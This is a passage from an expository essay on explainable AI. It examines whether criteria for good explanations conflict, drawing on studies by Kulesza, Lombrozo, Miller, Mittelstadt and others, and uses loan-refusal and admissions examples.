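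Most papers that measured quality tested only one or two of the twelve properties. The more recent *EXCODER* (2026), which explains how models classify data recorded over time, lists correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence as properties its tests cover. A method could still do well on all five without answering the question a particular person asked.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) lists more than 40 goals researchers have set for explainable AI and argues that meeting all of them at once is "neither technically feasible nor conceptually possible". Some of the goals do conflict. For example, the paper cites research showing that different mathematical definitions of fairness can contradict each other. But its list also includes privacy, security and legal compliance, so its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to six criteria for a single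 explanation.

The paper also argues that the goals depend on one another. Trust and accountability, for example, rely on explanations being faithful. Designers should therefore start with the more basic goals. Some of the goals closest to relevance are hard to test because researchers haven't defined precisely what makes an explanation understandable or suited to its context.

None of these reviews scores every family of methods on all six criteria, so a negative answer is based on partial reviews and the evidence about each method.

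### Conflicts and missing information

Two criteria conflict only if no explanation could satisfy both, even when the explainer has all the information it needs. An unknown foil is therefore not a conflict, because the lender can compare the two cases once the applicant mentions the colleague. Nor is it a conflict when selection fails because nobody has recorded which features are unusual. Many of the "partly met" verdicts reflect missing information like this.

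Some desirable properties of explanations do conflict. Caraker and colleagues, for instance, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete at once, but stability and completeness are not among the six criteria. Nauta and colleagues suggest two other possible conflicts, between completeness and compactness and between correctness and coherence, and warn that it may be unreasonable to expect a method to do well on everything.

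### Short explanations and complete ones

An explanation of the lender's formula can't both list all four terms and give no more than three reasons. An experiment on song recommendations suggests that leaving something out can also harm people's understanding.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, separate two ways to simplify an explanation, by reducing its *soundness* or its *completeness*. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth") and complete if it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). Their music recommender found artists popular with people of similar taste, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. Each of the 17 participants listened to up to eight recommended songs and received one of four kinds of explanation on paper.

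The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real decision trees. The least sound ones replaced all 100 trees with a rule based on a single feature, such as loudness. The researchers made explanations more complete by adding an overview of the process, the system's confidence and more of the listeners with similar taste.

| Soundness | Completeness | Participants' understanding | Perceived benefit for the effort |
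|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four highest scores | High |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Lower |
| High | Low | Among the lowest scores | Lower |
| Low | High | Second-highest average | Highest |

In a study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who received the soundest and most complete explanations understood the system best and thought the effort worthwhile. The researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm people and medium ones to work best.

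That result challenges the rule of thumb of one to three reasons, but the evidence is limited. Each group had only four or five people. The researchers scored understanding as correct statements minus incorrect ones, so people who had received more information also had more correct statements to repeat. A researcher also asked about every song, in sessions of up to two hours, which is far more attention than most people give to an explanation. And the aim was to help users correct the recommender, which requires knowing how the whole system works.

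Completeness therefore conflicts with selection, but faithfulness doesn't have to. "Your colleague has been in the job four years longer" is a short, true answer to the applicant's question about the colleague. The lender can provide the other terms if the applicant asks. Kulesza and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which users start with a specific example and can move to a more general account.

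Offering more detail on request won't help people who don't realise they need it. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one of their sheets listed every input. A good short answer may therefore have to state its limits, as Explanation Navigator does.

### Simple explanations and probable ones

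Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people prefer simple explanations for their own sake. In her first experiment, participants diagnosed an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. When a different group chose between two single diseases that each caused both symptoms, 92% chose the more common one.

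Preferring one disease to two can be reasonable. If all three are equally rare and unrelated, an alien is more likely to have one than two. But information about how common they are can reverse this. Suppose that in a population of 750 aliens, 10 have the disease that causes both symptoms, while 150 have each of the others. If those two diseases occur independently, the number of aliens with both is

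$$750 \times \frac{150}{750} \times \frac{150}{750} = 30.$$

The explanation with two diseases is then three times as probable.

In later experiments, Lombrozo found that people who had committed to a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. The preference for simplicity can therefore distort people's beliefs about the world as well as their choice of explanation. But people could overcome this preference when the probabilities clearly favoured the more complex explanation, so simplicity is a tendency that good evidence can correct rather than a requirement for explanations.

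The preference for simple explanations also depends on what people are explaining. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when people had two independent effects to explain, as with Treda's symptoms, and chose between one cause and two. It was modest when the more complex explanation had two causes jointly producing one effect. A loan refusal is one effect, so applicants may be willing to hear two reasons.

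They may also need two reasons. In the refused applicant's comparison with last year, neither the debt nor the missed payment is enough by itself, so giving only one would mislead the applicant about what needs to change. Neuroscience News reports that Vrantsidis, who later studied the subject with Lombrozo, similarly advises people to consider whether several factors are involved, including ones nobody has mentioned, to avoid errors from oversimplifying.

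Simplicity conflicts with probability only when the explainer doesn't know the causes. The lender can read the causes from its formula, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely each one is. A chatbot that explains its own recommendation may have to guess the causes, and people might then accept its simplest guess too readily.

### Unusual causes and general ones

Miller and colleagues report that people look for abnormal causes but also prefer general explanations, meaning ones that explain more events. These preferences seem to conflict, because an abnormal cause usually explains few other cases. Miller and colleagues don't discuss which preference people follow when the two conflict.

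Suppose most of a lender's refused applicants have low incomes, and one of them has also missed a payment. "Your income is too low" is the more general explanation because it applies to most of the refusals, while "You missed a payment" is the more unusual one.

The question often determines which cause to give. If the applicant asks why the lender approved someone with the same income but no missed payments, the answer is the applicant's missed payment. If a regulator asks why the lender refuses so many people, the answer is low income. The preferences still conflict if someone wants a single sentence to answer both questions. But the criterion of selection doesn't contradict itself, because it requires only the causes a person would pick out to answer a particular question.

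### Prior beliefs and the truth

Miller and colleagues also list coherence, or consistency with prior knowledge, among the things people prefer in explanations. Coherence can conflict with faithfulness when a model behaves strangely. Nauta and colleagues cite an example from Ribeiro and colleagues of an image model that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful to the model, but it does badly on a test of whether explanations highlight what people expect, which is the animal.

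If a model's real reasons contradict what people believe, an explanation cannot be both true and consistent with those beliefs, and no extra information can remove this conflict. The conflict also affects how researchers judge methods, since coherence is one of the two properties they test most often. A method could improve its coherence score by concealing the kind of mistake that a developer needs to find.

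But none of the six criteria requires an explanation to agree with prior beliefs. Relevance requires the explainer to consider what a person believes, and model reconciliation does this to correct the belief. Mittelstadt's list also includes novelty, so an explanation that only repeats what someone already believes would fail that criterion.

Jacovi and colleagues use "coherence" in another sense, which conflicts less with the truth. For them, a person's understanding is coherent if nothing the system does later contradicts it. Someone who believes the model recognises wolves by their ears would discover the mistake on seeing it label a husky in the snow as a wolf. But a false explanation can still meet this standard if nobody tries a case that would expose it. Jacovi and colleagues regard faithfulness as helpful but not necessary for success, so the faithfulness criterion is stricter than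 theirs.

### Persuasion and honesty

An explanation can mislead people even if everything in it is true. In an example Mittelstadt cites, a law school could explain an admissions decision by pointing to the applicant's ethnicity, entrance exam results or earlier grades. If the model depends on all three, a school that wants to avoid a discrimination complaint could mention only the grades. That explanation would be short and true of the model, but it would hide the role of ethnicity, which matters most to a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination.

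Mittelstadt also cites Mercier and Sperber's argument that people give reasons mainly to persuade others rather than to find the truth. An organisation that wants people to trust its system has an incentive to choose persuasive explanations. It may even prefer decisions that are easy to explain over ones that would be better for the person affected.

The music study suggests that honest explanations can sometimes be persuasive. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all received the single-feature rules. One couldn't understand why the system kept citing loudness and never energy. Most of those who received the soundest and most complete explanations correctly rated them as the most trustworthy. But people weren't good at identifying what was wrong with an explanation. They rated its accuracy and completeness nearly the same, even when the researchers had reduced only one.

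Honesty and persuasion therefore conflict only when the truth is unwelcome, and persuasion isn't one of the six criteria. In practice, an organisation can mislead by choosing which reasons to give, because every short explanation leaves something out. The applicant can't check whether an omission was meant to mislead, so someone with access to the model, such as an auditor, has to compare the reasons the organisation gave with the ones it left out.

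### Questions that have no foil

Contrast can't be a requirement for every explanation. Mittelstadt reports that the philosopher Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and argues that older theories of explanation could accommodate contrast anyway. If Ruben is right, contrast is more a way to choose which causes to give than a separate kind of explanation.

People also ask for explanations that don't concern the cause of an event. The philosopher Hempel's examples include explaining the rules of a contest, the meaning of a legal clause and how to bake a Sacher torte. Similarly, someone with a high criminal risk score might want to know how developers trained the model, which data they used, or why a court can legally use it. These requests are reasonable, but none has the form "why P rather than Q?"

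This objection limits the criterion but doesn't remove it, because someone who questions a refusal usually has a foil. Mittelstadt also notes Miller's conclusion that simplicity is not the only reason people prefer contrastive explanations to complete ones. A sensible criterion would require an explanation to address the person's foil if they have one.

### One explanation or several

Some needs conflict because different people have them, so Liao and Varshney want explanations to suit the recipient. Mittelstadt adds that urgency matters, since someone with little time may need a simpler answer.

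*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* illustrates this with two jobs. A person overseeing an AI system as it runs needs explanations quickly enough to correct an error. An auditor deciding whether the system may go on sale has more time but needs evidence about the whole system, including whether it is fair and robust, so the same explanation is unlikely to suit both.

Even a single user may need more than one method. The *Bridging* paper observes that designers meet most of the overseer's needs with scores for individual features, but that concept-based explanations are better at showing people how to act. It treats combining the two as future work.

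Because of these differences, no single explanation suits everyone, but one system could still give different people different explanations. It could tell an applicant the one way they differ from their colleague and show an auditor the entire formula, and both answers would be true. TalkToModel and SimXAI already choose between several methods according to the question. But the wording of a question doesn't always show who is asking or why, so the system may have to ask the user first.
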